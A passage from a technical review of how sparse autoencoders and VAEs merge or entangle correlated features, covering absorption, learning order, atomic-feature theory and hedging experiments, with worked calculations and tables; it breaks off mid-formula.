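In the opening table, whether the objective favors merging depends on which sound is A and which is B. If A is the bell and B is the bark, the bark occurs with the bell 360 times and alone 140 times. That ratio is 2.6, so the objective favors {A, B}, which keeps the sounds separate. If A is the bark and B is the bell, the bell occurs with the bark 360 times and alone 40 times. That ratio is 9, so the objective favors the merged dictionary.

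| Dictionary | Total loss over the 540 clips with a sound |
|---|---|
| Bell, bark | 85.5 |
| Bell, bell-and-bark | 97.1 |
| Bark, bell-and-bark | 75.0 |

An SAE with the last of these dictionaries would mislead an analyst about both sounds. Its bark latent would fire on only 140 of the 500 clips that contain a bark, a failure called absorption. It would also reconstruct a bell on its own as 0.43 of a bell plus 0.43 of a bark.

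Each test of the threshold compares only two dictionaries, and others can have a lower loss. Keeping the bell atom but tilting the bark atom about 13 degrees towards it lowers the loss from 85.5 to 82.0. A three-atom dictionary with the bell, the bark and the pair would have a loss of 66.2. *HiPACE* (2026) derives a threshold for the related choice between one atom for a general feature and separate atoms for its specific cases. It also warns that a trained dictionary can mix the two.

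If B never occurs without A, the merged dictionary never has to represent B alone, so even a small penalty favours it. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tests this with four features at right angles and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could fire only alongside another, absorption appeared, even though the SAE had as many latents as features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, cites a proof that the merged dictionary, {A, M}, is the best two-atom dictionary in this nested case, though his own grid of trained SAEs produced no mergers.

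Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under essentially the same loss. If one feature is active only when another is, as with "labrador" and "dog", an optimal dictionary can't have a separate latent for each unless their directions coincide. If it has a "dog" latent but none for "labrador", the "dog" latent must include the labrador direction, even if the two directions are at right angles.

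High correlation alone is not enough to make a model merge features. A set of features meets Dorrell's condition if, while any one of them is off, the others still reach both ends of their range. The bell and the bark meet it because each sometimes occurs at full strength without the other. The dictionary with a bark latent and a bell-and-bark latent also meets it, because those two latents never fire on the same clip. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so we can use it to rule out a dictionary but not to choose between two that pass.

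Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on the activations of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on web text. He found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. When he ran the same SAE on French Wikipedia, some pairs violated the condition. A latent for French loan words, which are rare in the English training text, was active on much of the French text. It was active every time a latent for a grammatical feature was active. On the SAE's training text, each latent in these pairs had sometimes been active without the other.

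### Learning order

Merging can also be temporary. Suppose a linear model learns to copy two features by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. The error in the weights along a direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance of the data along it. If each feature has variance σ² and their correlation is 0.8, the data has variance 1.8σ² along the direction of their sum and 0.2σ² along the direction of their difference, so the model learns the sum nine times as fast. When the error along the sum has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error along the difference is still at 60%. If training stopped then, the model would appear to have merged the features, even though it had room for both.

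Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, find a similar order in models trained to predict the next word. They start from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context (the text that comes before). An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. Singular value decomposition breaks the resulting table into patterns and gives each a singular value that measures its size. They argue that training builds the model's word and context vectors out of these patterns, and that the model learns patterns with larger singular values faster.

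Their small example uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The largest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. A model partway through training could therefore tell "dog" from "tulip" but not yet from "trout". It groups "dog" and "trout" because they follow similar contexts. Unlike the bell and the bark, they need never appear in the same sentence.

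The theory treats each context's vector as something training can set freely, although a real network computes it from the words. It also assumes at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, and its result about learning speed uses squared error instead of the usual loss for language models. The theory is therefore a better guide to the order of learning than to how long a real model would take to separate two particular words.

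Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) found in *Structure Before Collapse* that the grouping forms and then fades. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on 800 inputs. Each input combined an ID number, a shade such as dark red and a shape such as a small circle. The correct output was one of eight labels, such as RED_CIRCLE. Each label was a separate output that shared no parts with the others, so nothing in the correct answers linked a red circle to a red square.

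By epoch 30 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the largest model's representations of inputs with the same colour or the same shape had become more alike. By epoch 10,000 this similarity had weakened, and the representations had moved towards an arrangement with all eight labels equally far apart. The change was clearest in the larger models. Zhao and colleagues still found the early grouping when they compared only inputs with different labels, so it wasn't a side effect of inputs with the same label clustering.

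The early grouping made red circles and red squares more alike but not identical. Separating them later took thousands of passes over the same few hundred examples. A language model sees most of its training text far fewer times, so its training may end while related items still overlap.

### The theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that, under certain conditions, the directions an SAE finds are more than mixtures of things that occur together in its training text, even if compression, sparsity and learning order can all favour merging. The paper assumes that a language model builds each representation from a fixed list of M atomic features, with at most K active on any one input. M can be much larger than the number of dimensions, but K has to be small enough that the active features can be recovered from the representation.

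To illustrate the pressure against merging, they describe a person who looks out of the window each day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. In a very small vocabulary, the word "sidewalktree" would save one word in the dictionary and one in each description. But a tree on its own would then be a "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which takes two words instead of one. The person would also have to add "nosidewalk" to the dictionary, making it no smaller than one with "sidewalk" and "tree".

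The same arithmetic applies to the bell and the bark. With atoms for the bell and for the pair, an exact description of a lone bark needs √2 of the pair atom plus one unit of an extra "no bell" atom. These coefficients sum to about 2.4, compared with 1 for a bark atom. The argument depends on how often lone trees and lone barks occur, and on whether their descriptions must be exact. In the sparsity calculation above, merging gave a lower loss because the SAE could describe a lone bell inexactly, incurring a penalty for the error.

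The uniqueness theorem covers exact descriptions and assumes that every combination of K features occurs somewhere, at strengths varied enough that no simpler structure fits them. Under these conditions, Peng and colleagues show that no dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than K active atoms per input, and that any dictionary with fewer atoms in total must use at least 2K on some input. The atomic dictionary is the only one with the same M and K, apart from the order of its atoms. The theorem doesn't exclude a larger dictionary that has the bell, the bark and a third atom for the pair. It also doesn't apply if the bell never occurs without the bark, since some combinations are then missing.

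Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom and reconstruct their input only approximately. The recovery theorem covers these, under four main conditions:

- The SAE's limit on active latents equals K, the number the model really uses.
- The SAE's reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size.
- For every pair of features, when one is active the other is absent at least some fixed fraction of the time.
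- The strengths of the active features vary over their whole range, without bunching too tightly or leaving gaps.

An SAE with m latents then recovers every atom whose frequency p satisfies

p ≥ C × T(m)

where T(m) is the total frequency of all atoms rarer than the m-th most common, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As the SAE grows, T(m) shrinks and the list of recovered atoms gets longer, starting with the commonest.

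The guarantee is numerically weak. If frequencies fall off with the square of an atom's rank, the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of the SAE's size, so an SAE 32 times as large is guaranteed to recover fewer than six times as many. Peng and colleagues recovered many more atoms than this in simulations and think the bound is loose.

The condition most relevant to merging is that features sometimes occur apart. In the opening table, the bark is absent from 10% of the clips with a bell, and the bell is absent from 28% of the clips with a bark. The pair therefore meets the condition with a fraction of up to 10%. But C may depend on that fraction, and the theorem doesn't specify how fast the guarantee weakens as the features appear apart less often. Peng and colleagues point out that no method could separate two features that always occurred together in the training data.

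The limit on active latents explains why the theorem can favour separate atoms where the sparsity calculation favoured a merger. Peng and colleagues measure only reconstruction error, subject to the limit, so a second active latent adds no penalty. With a limit of two, separate bell and bark atoms reproduce every clip in the opening table exactly, while a merged dictionary, with atoms for the bark and the pair, has an error of 0.5 on each of the 40 lone bells, for a total of 20. With a limit of one, separate atoms miss one sound in each of the 360 joint clips, for a total error of 360, while the merged dictionary's error is still 20. A limit set too low therefore rewards merging, as does a penalty set too high, and nobody knows K in a real model.

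The theorem applies to any dictionary that meets the condition on reconstruction error, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will find one.

### Parents and children

The recovery theorem excludes pairs like "dog" and "labrador", because "labrador" never occurs without "dog". Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families with one parent feature and two children, where the parent is active whenever either child is and only one child is active at a time. A large enough SAE then has latents that fire on the same inputs as the parent and each child, though their directions may differ from the true ones.

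This seems to contradict the result that absorption lowers the loss. The difference comes from an assumption about strengths. If z₁ and z₂ are the strengths of parent and child, and a₁ and a₂ are their directions, then

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ − z₂)a₁ + z₂(a₁ + a₂)

The right-hand side is absorption. The child's latent now also carries the parent's direction, and the parent's latent drops to zero when the two strengths are equal. But if the child can be stronger than the parent, z₁ − z₂ is sometimes negative, which an SAE's codes don't allow. Peng and colleagues assume that the child can be stronger. In the *A is for Absorption* experiment, every feature had a strength of 1, so an SAE could use this rewriting. The relative strengths of a given pair in a real model determine which result applies.

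Peng and colleagues also describe SAEs too small to recover the atoms, and call a learned direction that combines several atoms a molecule. Suppose an SAE has only a few latents for "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of each animal. With two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires for pets in general. With three, each atom can have its own latent. A general feature can therefore be present in a small SAE, missing from a medium one and present again in a large one.

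### Testing the theory on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a text into a single list of numbers, which has 3,072 or 4,096 entries in these models. The training data came from 90 million texts. If SAEs recover atoms in order of frequency, many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one.

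Two directions counted as a match if the cosine between them was at least 0.7. Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in each of the five larger SAEs. Comparing the texts on which latents fired, instead of the directions, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

They also trained SAEs on five different selections of the texts, including one built from Wikipedia data and one without it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of SAEs. As a baseline, they ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, on the same selections. At most 15% of the PCA directions matched, with a median of 1%, so the overlap between SAEs isn't just a result of the selections having similar overall statistics.

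A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for ruling out mergers. A direction halfway between two atoms at right angles has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so a merged direction in one SAE would count as a match for either atom in another. Peng and colleagues also used a stricter count that drops any direction with more than one possible partner, which would exclude a merged direction if both atoms were in the other dictionary. The overlap barely changed under this count, ranging from 25% to 57% across the different selections of texts, so half-and-half mergers can't account for much of it.

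The parent and child features came from three sets of labelled examples: the first letters of words, places and species. On average, the SAEs recovered features at every level best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some general features disappeared and came back as the number of latents grew. In the Gemini SAE with 512 latents, a latent for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of the words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the closest match fired on only 24% of them, and another latent, a mixture of "ab" and "a", covered most of the rest. With 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent fired on 95% of them.

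The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest ones. This fits the bell and bark calculation, in which too low a limit made merging advantageous. It also suggests that a merged "ab plus a" direction comes from the SAE's settings, not from the embedding model.

Peng and colleagues' example of a molecule that mixes meanings is less clear. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini SAE fires on the word "transform", on electrical transformers and on the Transformers films and toys. They suggest that the SAE mixes these because they are correlated. But few texts are about both toy robots and power supplies, and the shared word could have given the features similar directions even if the topics rarely occur together. Peng and colleagues also treat the features of their largest SAE as stand-ins for the true atoms, so the example can't show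 whether those features are themselves merged.

The stability of SAE features also depends on the type of SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained from different random starting points and counts how many of the 50 most important features recur. With one type of SAE trained on GPT-2, 11% did. With a penalty on the latents' strengths added to the training objective, 98% did. The language model was the same in both cases, so a failure to recur is weak evidence that the model has no atoms, and recurrence may be partly due to the objective.

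Some merged latents can also persist. If bells and barks always occurred together in all five selections of data, a single latent for the pair would persist across sizes and match across selections, just as an atom would.

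## Experiments on models trained with known correlated features

Calculations can predict when merging lowers the loss, but not what a trained network will do. Beguš's generator was a poor test because he couldn't choose which sounds occurred together in his recordings. An experimenter who builds the training set can pick two features, set how strongly they correlate, and train the same model with and without the correlation. The models trained without it show how much apparent merging comes from the architecture or the measuring method. The experimenter also knows the true features and can test a model on combinations that the training data lacked.

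### Correlated factors in images

In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 image models on data with known correlated features. At the time, researchers mostly tested such models on images whose factors, such as size and colour, varied independently. Träuble and colleagues considered this unrealistic and gave the example of foot length and body height, which are correlated in real people. People can imagine a tall person with small feet, but a model trained on pictures of real people may learn a single "size" variable.

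The models were variational autoencoders (VAEs). In a VAE, an encoder turns an image into a few latent variables (ten in this study), and a decoder turns them back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises latent values that stray from the prior, a fixed distribution in which the latent variables are independent. The aim is a disentangled model, in which each factor has its own latent variable.

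Träuble and colleagues took images from three collections and correlated one pair of factors in each. In Shapes3D, which shows an object in a coloured room, they correlated the object's size with the azimuth, or viewing angle. In dSprites, a set of flat shapes, they used orientation and horizontal position. In MPI3D, which shows a robot arm, they used two of the arm's movements. Two more versions of Shapes3D paired the object's colour with its size or with the azimuth. With both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of a combination was

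p(c₁, c₂) ∝ exp( −(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ² )

A small σ keeps the images close to the line where the two factors are equal. Träuble and colleagues used σ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, which would give correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16 if the factors were continuous. The strongest of these is close to the 0.80 correlation between the bell and the bark. The control condition uses an infinite σ, which makes the factors independent.

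They trained six kinds of VAE, each with six settings and five random starting points per setting, for a total of 180 models per condition. The sixteen conditions account for 2,880 models, and the other 1,380 were trained for experiments on repairing the entanglement.

To measure entanglement, they trained classifiers to predict each factor from the latent variables and recorded how much each variable contributed. They then dropped all contributions below a cut-off and checked whether the remaining ones still linked two factors through a shared variable. A pair's score is the highest cut-off at which the two factors are still linked. For example, if one variable contributes 0.6 to predicting size and 0.4 to predicting azimuth, the pair scores 0.4, unless another route links the two factors at a higher cut-off.

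| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | Independent | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and azimuth | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: two arm movements | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Entanglement rises with correlation in all three datasets, but the effect is large only in Shapes3D. In MPI3D, the pair already scored 0.16 in the control condition, where its factors were independent, and the correlation added only 0.04.

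The size of the effect also depends on the measure. When Träuble and colleagues based the score on mutual information instead of the classifiers, the strongest correlation raised it from 0.14 to 0.34 in dSprites, but only from 0.17 to 0.28 in Shapes3D. Either score could exaggerate the sharing if the test images had the same correlation as the training images, because a variable that encoded only azimuth would then help to predict size.

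### Mixed variables, separate factors

Träuble and colleagues changed one latent variable at a time and looked at the images the decoder produced. When size and azimuth were strongly correlated in the training data, they typically found two latent variables that each changed both factors. One increased size and azimuth together, following the correlation, and the other moved them in opposite directions.

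Each of these variables is a merged unit, but the second variable encodes the difference between the factors, so size and azimuth can both be recovered from the two together. A shortage of latent variables can't explain the mixing, since the models had ten and Shapes3D has only six factors.

Träuble and colleagues confirmed this with combinations such as a large object at a small azimuth. At the strongest correlation, the most extreme of these has about 1/270,000 of the weight of a combination on the line, so they treat its probability as zero. The model they examined most closely still reconstructed such images, and its latent values for them fell about where one would expect from extending the pattern of the training images. A model that combined size and azimuth into a single variable could not have reconstructed a large object at a small azimuth.

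The usual disentanglement scores, which summarise all the factors in one number, showed no clear trend as the correlation increased. When Träuble and colleagues applied them to the two correlated factors alone, only the DCI score, which depends on how far each latent variable predicts a single factor, tracked the entanglement. An analyst who checks a model with an overall score could therefore miss that the model has merged one pair of factors.

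### The cost of independent variables

Träuble and colleagues explain the entanglement with a short proof. Suppose a model is disentangled and its prior makes the latent variables independent. The factors in the images it generates will then also be independent, so it will generate small objects at large azimuths as readily as any other combination. The training images contain few of these, so the model assigns probability to images that hardly occur and has less left for those that do. Its expected log-likelihood falls short of the best possible value by

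KL( p*(c) ‖ p_θ(c) )

which measures how far the model's distribution of factors, p_θ, is from the true one, p*. The gap is zero only if the distributions match, and a disentangled model can't match a correlated one. An entangled model can. For two normally distributed factors with equal variances, the sum and the difference are independent however strongly the factors correlate, so the model can assign one latent variable to each.

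The smallest gap a disentangled model can achieve is the mutual information between the factors. For normal factors with correlation ρ, this is

−½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

At the three approximate correlations in the experiment, the gap would be 0.65, 0.13 and 0.02 bits per image. These figures are only a guide because the factors weren't normally distributed, but they fit the finding that the models mostly separated weakly correlated factors, since a model gains almost nothing from entangling factors with a correlation of 0.16.

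The proof concerns the best possible likelihood, which training may not reach. It also doesn't determine how the factors mix. One latent variable could move both factors while another moved only azimuth, with no loss of likelihood. Träuble and colleagues cite work by Rolinek and others in which VAEs tended to align their variables with the directions of greatest variance. That may be why Träuble's group saw one variable along the correlation line and one across it.

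### Undoing the entanglement

If the two variables jointly preserve both factors, a few labelled images should be enough to separate them. Träuble and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the two entangled variables to the true size and azimuth, then replaced the variables with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images, the entanglement score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 at the second strongest. With 10,000 labels, the score at the strongest correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.15, well above the 0.07 for other pairs.

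The regression doesn't change the network, only how an analyst reads it. It works if the mixing is roughly linear and confined to two variables. It can fail for colours, which have no natural order. For colours, Träuble and colleagues used a small neural network and 1,000 labelled images in which the factors varied independently. The score for colour and size fell from 0.30 to 0.16, but the score for colour and azimuth fell only from 0.25 to 0.20.

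They also tried to prevent the entanglement during training, using pairs of images that differed in one factor. The pairs weren't labeled with the factor that differed, so the training procedure compared the latent values of the two images, treated the variable that differed most as the one that had changed, and averaged each of the others across the pair. Each factor therefore needed its own variable, because if a change in size alone changed two variables, the averaging would erase one of those changes and spoil the reconstruction.

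The resulting models were much better disentangled and often had perfect DCI scores, even at the strongest correlation. This was also true when the pairs themselves followed the correlation, so that a change in size was usually small and stayed close to what the azimuth predicted. The pairs didn't need to include unusual combinations, because they instead provided the information that only one thing had changed. Neighbouring frames of a video might provide this information in practice, but a collection of unrelated images would not.

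### Later work on correlated factors

In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022), Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues extended the design to several correlated pairs and more than 20,000 models. They also tested every model on images with independent factors, so correlations in the test images could not inflate the result.

Their remedy requires only that any value of one latent variable can occur with any value of another, however rarely, which is a weaker condition than independence. During training, they take every combination of the values two variables take in a batch of images, find the combination farthest from any real image in the batch, and penalise that distance. Variables that track the sum and the difference of two factors, such as size and azimuth, fail this requirement. The sum is highest only when both factors are at their maximum, and the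 difference is then zero.

This table gives median DCI scores on Shapes3D, out of 100, for a common type of VAE with and without the added penalty:

| Correlation in training | Standard VAE | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 91.2 |
| One pair | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| Two pairs | 55.6 | 67.6 |
| Three pairs | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| One factor correlated with all others | 38.0 | 63.5 |

A single correlated pair did not change the standard VAE's overall score, as the earlier finding about summary measures would suggest. But in dSprites, one pair reduced the score from 32.2 to 9.5. Träuble and colleagues had found only a small effect in dSprites using their classifier-based score, though with a weaker correlation.

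The penalty helps in every row but doesn't fully repair the damage. Roth and colleagues also tried it in a model with no independence prior. That model's score still fell from 78.3 without correlation to 47.5 with three correlated pairs, so the prior can't be the only cause of the entanglement.

Labelling every factor isn't enough either if the training objective requires the factors' representations to be independent. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) describes models with a separate group of latent variables for each labelled factor. Minimising the mutual information between the groups made performance worse when the factors were correlated, because a group that accurately describes size, for example, also carries some information about a correlated factor such as azimuth. Minimising the mutual information conditional on the factors worked better.

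*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a much smaller drop on Shapes3D with the correlations that Roth and colleagues introduced. The DCI score fell from 0.84 without correlation to about 0.80 with one, two or three correlated pairs. The experiment used only three random starting points, and the scores without correlation varied by about 0.1, so the drop may be noise. The method rewards the model when parts of different images combine into valid new ones, under mixing rules that the researchers specify. It doesn't assume independence, but the rules are another source of information from outside the images.

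### Ten thousand words in a small space

The image models had more latent variables than factors, but under superposition, correlated features may have to share space. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features tended to take directions at right angles if there was room and to lie side by side if there wasn't. Sometimes they merged completely. Prieto and colleagues point out that those experiments used simple correlated pairs, whereas in real text a few broad patterns account for much of the variation.

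They therefore used real text but kept the features known. They took the 10,000 most common words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the" and "of". Each training example is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which of these words appear in a passage, but not their order or how often they appear. An autoencoder compresses the list into m numbers and then reconstructs it. The correlations come from the text, so the researchers don't set them directly, but they can measure them exactly and change them by changing the length of the passages.

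If fᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 otherwise, the reconstruction is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

The direction wᵢ represents word i, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The first term is the word's own signal. The sum is interference from the other words present, and a word interferes more if its direction is close to wᵢ. The last term, bᵢ, is a constant for each word.

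Interference from unrelated words adds error to a word's reconstruction, but interference from words that tend to occur with it can help. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the autoencoder reconstructs it at about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" have directions close to that of "Christmas", so their presence raises this value. Prieto and colleagues found that interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages containing "Christmas".

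Some invented numbers show how this can work without creating a false "Christmas" in every passage about December. Suppose the word's own signal is 1 and its constant is −0.8:

- "Christmas" alone gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.
- "Christmas" with related words that add 0.8 gives 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.
- The related words without "Christmas" give 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

The reconstruction of "Christmas" stays low in unusual passages, where the word appears without the words that usually accompany it. "Beatles" is a more extreme case. The autoencoder hardly reconstructs the word when it appears alone, but accounts for more than half of its variance in ordinary text. An analyst who tested only ordinary passages could mistake the output for a fairly good "Beatles" detector, although it depends heavily on other words about the band.

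### Different geometries for the same features

How close two directions are also depends on the model's capacity. Prieto and colleagues showed this with 12 artificial features arranged in a circle, like the months. For each example, they picked a point on the circle and made features near it more likely to be present, so neighbouring features often occurred together and opposite ones rarely did.

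With fewer than six dimensions, the autoencoder arranged the features in a circle, with neighbours close together. From six to ten dimensions, it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Six dimensions are exactly enough for 12 features in such pairs. As with the code h = f₁ − f₂, two features can share a dimension because they rarely occur together, and ReLU removes the negative value that each produces for the other. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own direction at right angles to the rest, so the directions no longer reflected the correlations in the data, which had not changed.

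Prieto and colleagues found a similar change with the 10,000 words. When they compressed the words into 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but they returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

The formula helps to explain why. If a word's neighbours don't contribute to its reconstruction, its own signal has to be about 1, so representing d words this way requires squared weights that add up to about d. If the autoencoder instead stores m broad patterns shared by many words, the total is only m. For 10,000 words and 800 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 800, although an autoencoder of that size doesn't reconstruct every word well. Weight decay therefore favours shared patterns even when the autoencoder has more capacity.

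Common words also need fewer dimensions to be represented in separate directions. As the number of dimensions grew, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for the Roman numerals, which are rarer in the text, still formed an ordered pattern.

### Closeness and merging

A model can represent features in close directions without merging them. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, no two months had directions at right angles. Yet when Prieto and colleagues trained a linear decoder to recover each month from the compressed representation, it explained 98% of the variance.

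A merged direction could not plausibly do this. By the calculation for a single shared direction, storing only the sum of two equally common words with correlation ρ would preserve (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance of each. Preserving 98% would require a correlation of 0.96, so almost every passage with one word would also have to contain the other.

In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, they also classify 522 words as recoverable by a linear decoder and another 4,073 as recoverable only by a non-linear one, using a threshold of 0.5. By the same formula, a direction that stored only the sum of two words would explain at least half of each word's variance, even if the words were uncorrelated. The threshold is therefore too low to rule out mergers, and the counts may include words that aren't separable features.

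Words can also have close directions when the model represents them poorly, so a map of the directions can look much the same whether or not the words in a cluster are separable. Prieto and colleagues found that words for which the autoencoder explained less than 30% of the variance also formed clusters by meaning. With 200 dimensions, scientific words split into medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the autoencoder could reconstruct many of them only partly. It had stored enough information to place an astronomy word near other astronomy words, but often not enough to identify the word.

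Directions can also form meaningful patterns when features co-occur no more often than chance predicts. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the relative positions of pairs of US cities, such as whether Seattle is north-west of Denver. They chose the pairs so that no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, because coordinates were useful for the task. A linear decoder trained on some cities explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of others. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the part of the representation that held the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only that part. Two cities can therefore have similar representations because they are geographically close, even if they don't appear together more often than chance predicts in the training data.

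### From small models to large ones

These experiments show that correlation between features can cause entanglement and change geometry, since the same models behaved differently when only the correlation changed. They don't show that correlation caused any particular merger in a large language model, where retraining the whole model with one correlation removed would be too expensive.

The mechanisms may also differ. Language models don't normally have a prior that makes their internal variables independent, so the proof about VAEs doesn't apply to them. A language model also has to predict the next word rather than rebuild its input as an autoencoder does, so it may discard a distinction that doesn't affect the prediction and preserve a rare one that affects it a great deal. Prieto and colleagues found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer, but they trained it to list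 the words that had appeared so far, which is close to the autoencoder's task.

It is also unknown how much room a language model has for its features. The circle of 12 features changed to opposite pairs at six dimensions, and the word clusters weakened between 200 and 800 dimensions. To predict which arrangement a language model will use, one would need to know how many features it represents, how common each is and how they correlate. Prieto and colleagues knew all of this in advance from their word list, but analysts studying a language model have to estimate it, often with an SAE that may itself merge features.

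## Merging caused by the sparse autoencoder rather than the model

An SAE can merge two features even when they have separate directions in the activations it is trained on. Researchers have shown this by training SAEs on made-up activations. They choose a direction for each feature, then create each activation by adding up the directions of the features present. These experiments involve no language model, so if a latent mixes two features, the mixing comes from the SAE.

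### One latent for two features

Chanin and colleagues built the smallest possible case of hedging. They used two features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space, each with a strength of 1 when present. Feature 1 occurs in 25% of inputs. The SAE has one latent and a decoder bias, a fixed vector that it adds to every reconstruction. One latent is too few for both features, so an analyst would want it to represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2.

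The researchers varied how often feature 2 occurs with and without feature 1:

| Relation between the features | Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | What the latent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | Feature 1 |
| Nested | 20% | 0% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, if the sparsity penalty is weak |
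| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

A rough calculation that ignores the sparsity penalty explains the pattern. Suppose the latent fires exactly when feature 1 is present. The reconstruction then can't depend on whether feature 2 is present, so squared error is lowest when the reconstruction includes feature 2 at its average strength. For independent features, that average is 0.2 whether or not feature 1 is present. The bias can supply 0.2 of feature 2 on every input, so the latent doesn't need to add any. Consistent with this, Chanin and colleagues found that the latent represented only feature 1 and the bias pointed along feature 2 with a size of 0.2.

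If the features are correlated, the average depends on feature 1, and the latent has to supply the difference:

P(feature 2 | feature 1) − P(feature 2 | no feature 1)

The mixing is 0.2 for the nested features, 0.1 for the positively correlated ones and −0.1 for the anti-correlated ones, so its sign matches the sign of the correlation.

In the nested case, the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1, slightly more than the calculation predicts. The encoder had also picked up feature 2, so the latent fired more strongly when both were present. To include this effect, suppose the encoder and decoder share a direction at an angle θ from feature 1. If feature 1 occurs alone with probability p and with feature 2 with probability q, the average squared error is

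p sin²θ + q(1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the error on inputs with feature 1 alone, which grows as the latent tilts away from feature 1. The second is the error on joint inputs, which shrinks as the latent tilts towards the halfway point. The total is lowest when tan 2θ = 2q/p, so the best direction is tilted if the two features ever occur together. In the nested case, p is 0.20 and q is 0.05, so the best angle is about 13 degrees, which gives 0.24 of feature 2 for each unit of feature 1.

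Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for two other sets of frequencies. When feature 1 appears alone in 30% of inputs and with feature 2 in 10%, the formula gives an angle of 17 degrees, which lowers the error from 0.100 to 0.070. When the two frequencies are swapped, the angle is 40 degrees and the error falls from 0.300 to 0.046. The latent is then close to an even mixture of the two features, although the features are still at right angles.

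A stronger sparsity penalty helps only when the features are positively correlated. In that case, adding some of feature 2 to the encoder makes the latent fire on inputs that contain feature 2 alone, which increases the penalty. The latent was mixed at a penalty weight of 0.001 but not at 0.1. If the features are nested, feature 2 never occurs alone, so there are no extra firings to penalise. If they are anti-correlated, the negative component makes the latent fire less, so the penalty doesn't discourage mixing. When there are enough latents for both features, the penalty can even encourage merging, as the earlier calculation for the bell and the bark showed.

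If an SAE had one latent that fired only on barks, its decoder direction would include the bell component of 0.72 from the earlier compression calculation, even if the network stored the two sounds at right angles. An analyst who assumed that the network itself used this direction would conclude that the network had merged the sounds.

When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both the positively correlated and the anti-correlated features exactly, even with the weak penalty. Correlation therefore caused mixing only when the SAE had too few latents.

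### Hedging in SAEs trained on a language model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues needed an indirect test. If an existing latent includes part of a feature that has no latent of its own, it should lose that part once a new latent represents that feature.

They trained an SAE, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on the same further text. For each original latent i, they took the difference δᵢ between its decoder directions in the two versions. The hedging degree is

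h = average over original latents of ( ‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖ )

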